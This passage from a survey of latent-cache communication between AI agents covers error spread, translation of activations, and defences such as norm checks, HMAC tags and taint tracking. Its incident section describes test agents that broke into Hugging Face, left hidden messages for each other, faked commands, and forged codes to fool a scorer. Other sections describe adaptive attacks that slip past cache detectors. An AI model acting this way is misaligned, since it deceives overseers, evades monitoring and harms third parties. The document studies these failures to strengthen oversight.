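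These results are much worse for LatentMAS than those Zou and colleagues reported, and worse than the near tie with text in the *LatCom* comparison. Programming tests account for much of the difference. With the 8B model, invalid programs rose from 35 to 207 on one set of 378 problems when the agents reasoned without words. Without the two programming tests, the average loss is about 3 points for the 4B model and 4.5 for the 8B model. The 8B team scored 92.3 percent on GSM8K, close to the 93.8 percent in the original paper, so the system was working on at least some tasks. Zou and colleagues also found that removing *W*ₐ lowered accuracy, the opposite of the 8B result here. Each main comparison in *LatentLens* used a single run, but differences of 15 points or more are too large to put down to chance.

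### Deleting most of the cache

If a full cache contains a lot of useless or distorted material, deleting some of it might help. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tested this with LatentMAS. After an agent finishes its wordless reasoning, the method measures how much attention that reasoning gave to each position in the agent's prompt. It keeps the 10 to 20 percent of positions that received the most attention and deletes the rest. It then makes a short summary of the deleted information that the remaining values lack, and adds it to each of those values. The method keeps the entire cache of the reasoning itself.

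The table compares the full cache with this method and with a version that deletes nearly all of the agents' prompts. All scores are percentages for Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Full cache | 10 to 20% of the prompts | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.9 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 58.2 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.9 | 68.3 | 64.6 |
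| GSM8K | 89.0 | 87.5 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | 39.3 | 34.0 | 29.8 |
| MedQA | 61.7 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 92.0 | 90.8 | 85.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.0 | 85.8 | 79.7 |
| Average | 65.4 | 65.2 | 62.5 |

On average, the compressed cache did about as well as the full one. It did better on both AIME competitions, but only by one problem on each. The full cache did better on questions that depend on facts, and its largest lead was 5.3 points on GPQA. Li, An and Du suggest that deletion may remove noise on tasks where the prompt contains redundant material, but they present this as a conjecture.

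Together with *LatentLens*, the last column suggests that the prompts are a more useful part of the cache than the wordless reasoning. Yang and colleagues gained 6.2 points with Qwen3-4B when they removed the reasoning and kept the prompts. Li, An and Du lost 2.9 points when they removed most of the prompts but kept the reasoning. Their set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. An agent's reasoning steps are also where a new mistake would appear.

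This kind of compression probably wouldn't remove a falsehood. It keeps whatever the sender's reasoning attended to most, so if the sender based its conclusion on a wrong elevation, that elevation is likely to remain. The correct figure, which the sender overlooked in another paragraph, is more likely to be deleted.

### Messages from the wrong question

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026), Zhang and Emu separate the effect of getting any message from the effect of getting the right one. They run the receiver with no message, with the sender's message about the current question, and with a message of similar length that the sender produced for a different question. Everything else stays the same. The net effect then splits into two parts:

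right message − no message = (other message − no message) + (right message − other message)

The first part is the effect of any well-formed message, and the second is the additional effect of the relevant content. They applied this split to LatentMAS with 40 wordless steps. Effects are in percentage points.

| Test and model | Questions | Any message | Relevant content | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
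| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | −2.97 | +2.34 | −0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | −1.56 | +1.56 | 0.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

On GSM8K, receiving any message lowered the 4B model's score by about 6 points, but relevant content raised it by about 5, so the net effect was small. Both effects reversed direction with the 8B model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem, possibly because the receiver had a limit of 2,048 tokens. If a message of any kind made it finish sooner, it would reach that limit on fewer problems.

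The samples are small. The 8B model's reversal on GSM8K comes from 60 questions run twice, so the 2.29-point loss is about three answers out of 120. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar swap with 500 questions and five runs per test. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 1.5 points higher with the right cache than with another question's cache, and the 8B model scored the same with either. The reversal was therefore probably chance, but the small benefit for the 4B model may be real.

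The standard prompt for the last agent in LatentMAS includes a warning that the latent information might be irrelevant and an instruction to ignore it if it doesn't help. This may help explain why irrelevant messages do so little harm here.

The receiver is much more vulnerable to errors when it needs something only the sender knows. In the test with made-up names and signal words, Cheng and colleagues also gave receivers a cache built from a different set of facts. Receivers followed these wrong facts much as they would have followed the right ones. With Qwen3-8B, about 11 percent of answers were right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. About 64 percent matched the wrong cache's answer, compared with 21 to 23 percent when the cache contained nothing relevant.

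A channel that transfers little content should also transfer few specific errors. In the same test, swapping the cache lowered accuracy by 89 points when receivers got the full cache, by about 9 when they got 11 selected layers out of 36, and by almost nothing with the published version of C2C. That version didn't give receivers either the wrong facts or the right ones.

Deliberately altered caches can also sharply lower accuracy, a threat that *KVMARK* addresses.

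### A channel that receivers learn to follow

Training can make a receiver depend more heavily on messages. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) ran the swap on a different type of model. A diffusion language model starts with a text of blanks, then fills it in and revises it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Two copies of one such model, Dream-7B, worked on 1,000 science questions with eight answer options each. Each question required combining two facts, and each copy saw only one. A message was four vectors of 128 numbers each. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained only the parts that write and insert messages.

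| Message to the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Right message, four exchanges | 80.8% |
| Message from another question, four exchanges | 46.8% |
| Right message, one exchange just before answering | 87.8% |

The wrong message did far more harm than no message. It made the receiver miss more than a third of the questions it would have answered correctly alone, or at least 25.8% of all questions. In Zhang and Emu's test, by comparison, a message from a different question lowered the 4B model's GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

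The training probably explains much of this difference. It rewarded messages for preserving the answer to the question, then fitted the receiving side to prompts that point toward an answer. Wherever possible, the swapped message came from a question with a different answer, so it usually pointed toward a particular wrong option. LatentMAS has no such training, and another question's cache in GSM8K contains no answer that fits the receiver's problem. The diffusion result suggests a risk in training channels only on accurate messages. Since the experiment didn't include a text version, it doesn't show whether a trained text channel would be safer.

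One late message beat four exchanges by 7 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.6). Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages, sent before either copy had worked out what its own fact implied, interfered with the other copy's reasoning. More exchanges helped in another task, where one copy knew which of ten codes to look up and the other had the list, so the first had to send a request before the second could reply. Two-stage communication gave 100 percent accuracy on that task, compared with 10.8 percent for one late message.

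### Errors in teams that use words

Researchers have studied the spread of falsehoods more directly in teams whose agents write to each other. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into six kinds of team, including chains, debates and a mesh of densely connected agents. The teams used three Qwen models, with 9 billion, 14 billion and 122 billion parameters, to answer HotpotQA questions. The researchers placed the error either in material that all the agents shared or in only one agent's input.

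Averaged over the six kinds of team, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when every agent saw the error, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did. The one-agent result is more informative about how errors travel, because the other agents could get the falsehood only through messages. In these teams, most errors that started with one agent evidently didn't change the final answer.

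Team structure made a large difference when every agent saw the error. With the 14B model, the mesh started with a higher score but lost more, falling from 38 to 8 percent, while a team that revised its work in response to feedback fell only from 34 to 28 percent.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from the behavior of individual agents. Their model, REPA, compares a normal run with a run that contains an error. For each agent, it estimates how strongly a change in the input affects the output. In a simple chain with one type of error, these effects multiply:

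change in the final output = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ × change in the first input

Here *m*₁ is the first agent's response, and so on. If the three responses were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, a fifth of the original change would reach the end. An agent with a response above 1 would amplify the error. When several paths lead to the same agent, REPA adds their contributions. It also tracks several types of error at once.

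REPA ranked team designs and error placements by how strongly their outputs would change, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones. A simpler model that predicted the change in the final output directly from the initial error reached 0.47. REPA had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of each change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler model.

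The same approach can help find the source of a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified that agent in 77 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a method that measured only how much each agent's behavior had changed. In a separate repair test, restoring the original instructions of one agent that REPA chose raised accuracy from about 17 to 31 percent, close to the undamaged team's 32 percent. REPA relies on a language model to read the agents' inputs and outputs and score the differences, so applying it to a team that exchanges caches would require a way to score differences between caches.

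### Words and latent messages over several steps

One experiment compares text and latent messages over a longer chain, though it tests whether information survives, not whether errors spread. Rossi and colleagues divided documents of 100,000 to 246,000 tokens among four agents. Each agent read the previous agent's message and its own quarter of the document, then sent a message to the next. A fifth agent answered a question. In the text version, each agent wrote a report. In the latent version, each agent selected the positions that mattered most for the question from both the message it had received and its own reading.

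| Receiver and senders | Reports in words | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 38.7% | 48.0% |

Selecting positions was also about 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast. The test had only 50 questions, which the researchers took from an easier set because many written reports had hit their length limit in a first attempt. Heavier compression removed the advantage, and when Qwen3-8B kept only one position in 128, accuracy fell to 32.7 percent.

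The result supports the claim that rewriting loses information, but it's weaker evidence for passing internal states. Rossi and colleagues point out that agents could send most of a message as token IDs, because the selected positions come from the document. Much of the latent message is therefore a set of excerpts, which agents that communicate in words could also send. Exact excerpts also avoid the distortion that builds up in wordless reasoning, but they repeat any falsehood in the document word for word.

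No published study seems to have put the same error into a text chain and a latent chain and followed it through several handoffs. *LatentLens* compares the accuracy of text and latent chains of four agents, but doesn't insert errors. The tests that do use wrong messages, including those in which Li, Yang and colleagues measured revision rates, cover only one handoff.

In such a test, researchers could give the first agent in a chain an article with one wrong elevation, then count how often that figure appears in the final answer after one, two and three handoffs. The agents would pass written summaries in one version and full caches in another. A third version could pass the first agent's whole text unchanged, to separate the effect of the message's form from that of its content.

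In REPA, an error that all the agents saw did far more damage than one that only a single agent saw. Errors might do similar damage when agents forward their full caches, because every later agent can then attend to the original wrong sentence.

Full caches could also make some mistakes easier to correct. Suppose the article gives the right height for Texas, but the first agent confuses it with Alaska's. A written summary would contain only the wrong figure, so the next agent would have nothing to check it against. A full cache would include both the agent's mistake and the article's correct sentence. Full caches may therefore do more harm than summaries when the article is wrong, and less when the article is right but the first agent misreads it.

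## Tests of whether people can inspect latent messages

Tracing where a mistake entered a team of agents requires reading what the agents told each other. Investigators did this on an unusual scale after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files from the shared store, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

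### What a written record allows

The researchers could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could also work out that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they wanted to fool the scorer.

The researchers could follow an idea through the group because they could match each message to the agents that wrote and read it. One agent had sent about 10 percent of all work assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that began with that agent's assignments. The operator of any team would want to trace an error in the same way, to learn who stated it first, who repeated it and who acted on it.

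The record was incomplete because agents also exchanged files in other places and most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more convincing fakes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, adds in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people; the fakes were meant for the scorer.

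The messages were also hard to understand, which shows that people can read text and still miss some of what it conveys. Many were strings of capitals, code names and abbreviations that made no sense without their context. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The model made mistakes that they missed for some time, and its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running the same model.

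A record also does no good until someone reads it. At the time of the incident, OpenAI wasn't running the system that now monitors its models' written reasoning. According to the company's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

If the agents had exchanged caches, the investigators would have had all these problems and several more. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts with a simple text search for the board's location, but a cache contains no text to search. To make up for this, researchers have tried translating caches into words, sending readable summaries with them, and proving where they came from.

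### Scoring a translation

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, worked with small networks that had learned to exchange vectors while solving tasks together, such as picking out a color or driving cars past each other. There were no examples of vectors paired with their English equivalents. The researchers therefore treated a vector and an English phrase as equivalent if they led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For each vector *v*, they looked for the phrase *w* with the smallest

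distance(*v*, *w*) = average of KL( beliefs after *v* ‖ beliefs after *w* )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a vector leaves the listener 90 percent sure that the other car will turn left and 10 percent sure that it will turn right. A phrase that leaves the listener 85 percent sure of a left turn is at a distance of about 0.01, and one that leaves it undecided is at about 0.37. Players that communicated through such translations did nearly as well as players with a common language.

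This score measures a message's effect on its receiver, which is what an auditor cares about. However, it requires a list of situations the speaker might be in, which researchers can write for a driving game but not for an agent that has read 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score translations in a way that needs no such list. They train two copies of the model whose activations they want to read. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If it gets close, the paragraphs must have preserved much of what distinguished that activation from others. The score is

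fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

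About half of that final score may come from describing what the model had read, which an auditor who has the text already knows. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never had an activation as input, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that came before each activation. This training alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

The explanations have still been useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Explanations of the activations suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

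The researchers also tested whether an explanation described something that affected the model's output. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", according to the explanation. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

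### Why a fluent translation can be wrong

Explanations often contain false details. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false details usually fit the text's general theme, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the explanations of several neighboring tokens. The score probably does little to discourage these errors, because the reconstructor can get close to the right activation if the explanation names the dynasty, and adding the wrong king may change its output only slightly.

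Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can show that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Texas" whenever an activation was about Alaska and "Alaska" whenever it was about Texas. If the reconstructor switched the names back before computing its answer, the score would be the same as for an accurate pair. But a person reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that the highest point in Texas is 20,310 feet, which is the height of Alaska's highest point. The score measures only how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from the verbalizer's text, which it can do even if the two copies don't use words as people do.

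Denamganaï therefore tested what a reader can learn from the explanations. For each of about 95 real conversations with a chatbot, a generator wrote one short true account and several false ones, which differed from it in one or two claims. A language model acting as judge then ranked the accounts using either the explanation of an activation or the full transcript. A judge may be able to guess which account is true from its wording alone, so the study measured how much the right evidence improved on evidence from a different conversation:

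gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

A judge's gain is how much the right evidence raises its score over shuffled evidence, as a share of the largest possible increase. Going from 40 percent to 47 percent, for example, would be a gain of 7/60, or about 12 percent. The judge gained about 12 percent from reading the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent from those for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. With the transcript, the same judge gained 92 to 100 percent.

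The explanations did much better when the task was only to pick out which conversation an account came from. For Qwen, methods that used the explanation or the activation achieved gains of 58 to 74 percent on this task. This fits the pair's training, which rewards an explanation for pointing to one activation but does not require it to rule out a similar but false description. An auditor may get a good answer about whether a message is about Texas, but probably not about what height it gives.

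The comparison with the transcript may seem unfair, since Denamganaï proves that an explanation of an activation can't contain more information than the transcript about facts the transcript settles. Translating activations is most valuable for questions the text leaves open, such as why a model gave an answer. The study tested one such case by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and running the model with and without it, to see whether the hint had caused its answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect the hint's influence, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

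This result is discouraging for audits of latent messages, because someone investigating a planted instruction would have much the same question, namely whether the instruction caused an agent to send what it sent. But the probe's success shows that the information was there. A team that already knows what it is looking for might do better with a probe than with a general translation.

The study used two fairly small models, but Anthropic applies the method to much larger ones. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company now bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

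A latent message also contains far more than these tools can translate at once. A natural language autoencoder translates one activation at one position, from the single layer it was trained on. The cache for 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia has keys and values from 36 layers at every position, and even one explanation per position would give an auditor 40,000 short texts to read. Generating them would take far longer than writing the summary that the cache replaced. Operators could translate a sample of messages, or wait until something had gone wrong, but then the translation couldn't stop a bad message before the receiver used it.

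### A readable summary beside the cache

Another approach, used by HyLaT, is to send words and numbers together. *When Latent Agents Lie* describes hybrid latent-text communication as a way to keep more control than a fully latent exchange allows. But people could safely ignore the numbers only if the words contained everything that mattered, in which case the receiver wouldn't need the numbers either.

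*When Latent Agents Lie* tested how well written statements work as a check on latent messages. Its main experiment used 65 questions from HiddenBench, a set of problems in which each participant has only some of the clues. The specialists and coordinator were copies of Qwen3-4B, as in the team described earlier. Every specialist wrote a short statement, and in the latent version it also sent its full cache.

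The coordinator answered 22 questions correctly with caches (33.8 percent) and 15 with the statements alone (23.1 percent), a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.14). The difference was larger with Qwen3-8B, which answered 27 correctly with caches and 17 without. On 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 24.4 to 45.0 percent, which is very unlikely to be chance. However, the models could write at most 32 tokens at a time, while the caches averaged 279 megabytes per HiddenBench question. The experiment shows that caches beat very short messages, but a longer written report might have closed much of the gap.

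The researchers then corrupted only the part of one specialist's cache that held its wordless reasoning, either by replacing it with random numbers or by multiplying it by eight. They left the specialist's written statement unchanged. The coordinator got 21 answers right in a second run of the same system, and each change reduced that score to zero.

A checker that read the statements and could exclude a specialist gave little protection. With the checker, the coordinator answered 10 questions correctly when the cache held random numbers and 9 when the attack had multiplied its values. Even this partial recovery may have been luck, because the checker excluded so many specialists that it would sometimes have removed the corrupted one by chance.

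The checker's results with a specialist that also lied in words support this explanation. It excluded 33 of the 65 liars (51 percent) and 89 of the 188 honest specialists (47 percent), so it did little better than chance. With a liar present, the coordinator's score fell from 15 to 13. When every specialist was honest, the checker raised the estimated time per question from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for the team that used only words.

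The checker was poor, but the design also does not force the statement to agree with the cache. When the cache was corrupt and the statement was honest, even a perfect reader of statements would have had no reason to object.

### Looking for abnormal numbers

A system can also inspect the cache without translating it. The researchers compared the size of the numbers in each specialist's wordless reasoning with the size of the other specialists' numbers. If one specialist's numbers were more than 1.25 times the typical size, the system removed its cache. This rule removed every cache that contained random or multiplied values and did not exclude any honest specialist. The coordinator's score recovered to 22 and 25.

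The rule failed against an attacker that knew how to avoid it. With full access to the coordinator's model, the researchers searched for changes to the caches that would make the right answer less likely while keeping the numbers at a normal size. The score fell to 5, and the rule caught none of the 65 altered caches. A trained detector was also tested, and once the attacker had adapted to it, it did no better than removing specialists at random.

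The attacker must run a separate search for each question, with access to the coordinator's internal calculations. Changes copied from one question to another did much less damage, or none, so the size rule could still help against faults and crude tampering. Like the guard for translated caches described earlier, it did well until attackers adapted to it.

### Proving where a cache came from

Cryptographic checks are more reliable, but they only show whether anyone changed the cache after the sender produced it. *When Latent Agents Lie* uses a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute.

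1. The sender and receiver agree on a secret key that no one else has.
2. The sender runs its finished cache through SHA-256, a standard function that reduces data of any length to 256 bits. Changing even one number in the cache gives a completely different result.
3. It puts this result into a short record, called a manifest, along with its own identity, the session, the name of the model, the shape of the cache and a fingerprint of its written statement.
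4. It computes the tag from the manifest and the key, and sends the tag with the cache:

   tag = HMAC(key, manifest)

5. The receiver computes the fingerprint of the cache that arrived, rebuilds the manifest and computes the tag again. If the two tags differ, it refuses the cache.

An attacker can change the cache in transit, but can't compute a matching tag without the key. The tag also covers the session, which prevents the attacker from reusing an honest cache from an earlier task, and the written statement, so nobody can later pair that statement with a different cache.

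In the researchers' test, the system accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The test used stored descriptions of caches from earlier runs because the researchers hadn't kept every cache in full. In separate tests on actual numbers, the system rejected a cache in which a single value had changed. Perfect scores are expected because the calculation is exact and involves no judgment.

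The experiment also compared ways a receiver could respond after rejecting a cache. The table shows the number of correct answers when the adaptive attack had been applied to one specialist's cache.

| What the coordinator used | HiddenBench (65 questions) | HotpotQA (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| All caches, no attack | 21 | 47 |
| All caches, one altered | 5 | 16 |
| Only the other specialists' caches | 22 | 45 |
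| The others' caches and the attacked specialist's written statement | 12 | 46 |

Leaving out the rejected cache restored almost all the lost accuracy. Replacing the cache with the specialist's statement worked equally well on HotpotQA but poorly on HiddenBench, so a message in words isn't always a good fallback.

The tag doesn't prove that the sender told the truth, so the specialist that lied in *When Latent Agents Lie* would pass every check. If an honest agent misreads a table and its cache represents the highest point in Texas as 20,310 feet, the tag will still be valid. It will also be valid if an attacker controls the sender, because the sender computes the tag after producing the false cache.

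The protection also depends on the key. The agents in the OpenAI incident had to retrieve secret codes to prove they had completed their tasks, and the test generated those codes with the same kind of function. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the codes themselves. One confirmed that the default key gave the right code.

Both sides hold the key to this kind of tag, so it isn't strictly a digital signature. If they later disagree about who sent a false cache, an outside auditor can't use the tag to settle it, since the receiver could have computed it too. With a public-key signature, only the sender holds the signing key and anyone can verify the result, which would suit teams whose agents belong to different companies.

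A watermark is embedded in the data itself instead of attached as a separate tag. *KVMARK*, the paper on protecting caches mentioned earlier, also addresses tampering. Like a tag, a watermark can help establish where a cache came from, but it can't show that the content is true.

Knowing which model produced a cache is still useful. In the experiments on planted instructions, a hardened model lost most of its protection when an ordinary model read the document for it. A manifest identifies the model that produced the cache, so a receiver could reject caches from models without the same training. An operator could also track which senders had been wrong before, as people do when deciding whom to trust.

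### Recovering the text behind a cache

A cache that people can't read directly may still reveal everything the sender read. In the first layer, a model computes the value at each position from that token's embedding alone, because attention hasn't yet added information from other positions. Anyone with a copy of Qwen3-8B can compute the first-layer value for every token in its vocabulary and compare these values with those in the cache. The match at each position identifies the original token, so they can recover the whole text word for word.

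This makes full caches a poor choice when agents hold private information. Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's file and has to tell another company's agent only whether a drug is safe. In words, it can send a single "yes", but sending its full cache would also send the contents of the file. Compression or translation would make an exact match harder, but may not remove the risk. *When Latent Agents Lie* cites work that reconstructed information from embeddings and activations. It also describes LCGuard, which treats shared caches as working memory and studies ways to transform them so that agents can share them more safely.

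The same weakness could help auditors, who could recover the text that a sender had read, run the same model on it and compare the new cache with the one that arrived. A corrupted cache would differ from the new one, even if the attacker had kept its numbers at a normal size. The specialist that lied was following instructions in its prompt, and an auditor who recovered the prompt would see them.

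*When Latent Agents Lie* doesn't test this approach, which has several limits. Rerunning the sender takes as much computation as the original run, so operators could do it only for a sample of messages. The same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, which could let an attacker hide small changes. The wordless steps in a cache don't correspond to any token, so an auditor could confirm that the model produced them without learning what they mean.

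### Whether people should insist on text

The researcher Eric Drexler, who has argued that AI systems could communicate in richer languages made of vectors, thinks that models could explain such messages to people, but he considers it unwise to rely on this. The simplest way would be to give the cache to another copy of the receiver and ask it to restate the content. This works to some extent, since a receiver restated the medical plan from 16 StateBridge vectors, but a reader couldn't have told which parts came from the message and which from the model's own knowledge.

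Others want to keep text wherever people have to oversee what AI systems do. Their arguments so far mostly concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from many organizations, argues that people can monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Marcus (2026) takes a harder line in *Red Alert*, objecting to a technique that OpenAI was reportedly exploring, in which models would reveal less of their thinking.

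The argument for text is in one way stronger for messages than for reasoning. A model's chain of thought may leave out what mattered, because the model can write down one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another. When agents communicate only in words, a reader may miss something in a message but can read everything the receiver was sent. This is no longer true when an agent sends a cache, even if a summary goes with it.

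However, text is becoming less informative about what happens inside models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. If agents do more of their thinking without writing it out, their messages may report only conclusions. People would then need tools that read activations even if every message were in words. Those tools are still immature and need improving, but that is not a reason to give up text in the meantime.

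The two positions can be reconciled, because a team can use both kinds of message. An agent could pass on its cache of a document that the operator also has as text, and write its own conclusions and requests in words. People could then read the parts that only the agent could have supplied. This would save less time than a fully latent system, since writing causes most of the delay. The cache could also still mislead the receiver, so the operator would need to know which model had produced it and that nobody had changed it since.

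Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that security shouldn't depend entirely on interpreting models, because both a model's words and the concepts researchers extract from its activations can misrepresent what it is computing. He recommends adding controls that don't require interpretation, such as taint tracking, in which a system labels data that came from a model and prevents it from affecting certain parts of the system. An operator could similarly require a person's approval before anything an agent derived from a web page could trigger a payment. This rule would cover both summaries and caches, provided that the system kept the label attached whenever one agent passed data to another.
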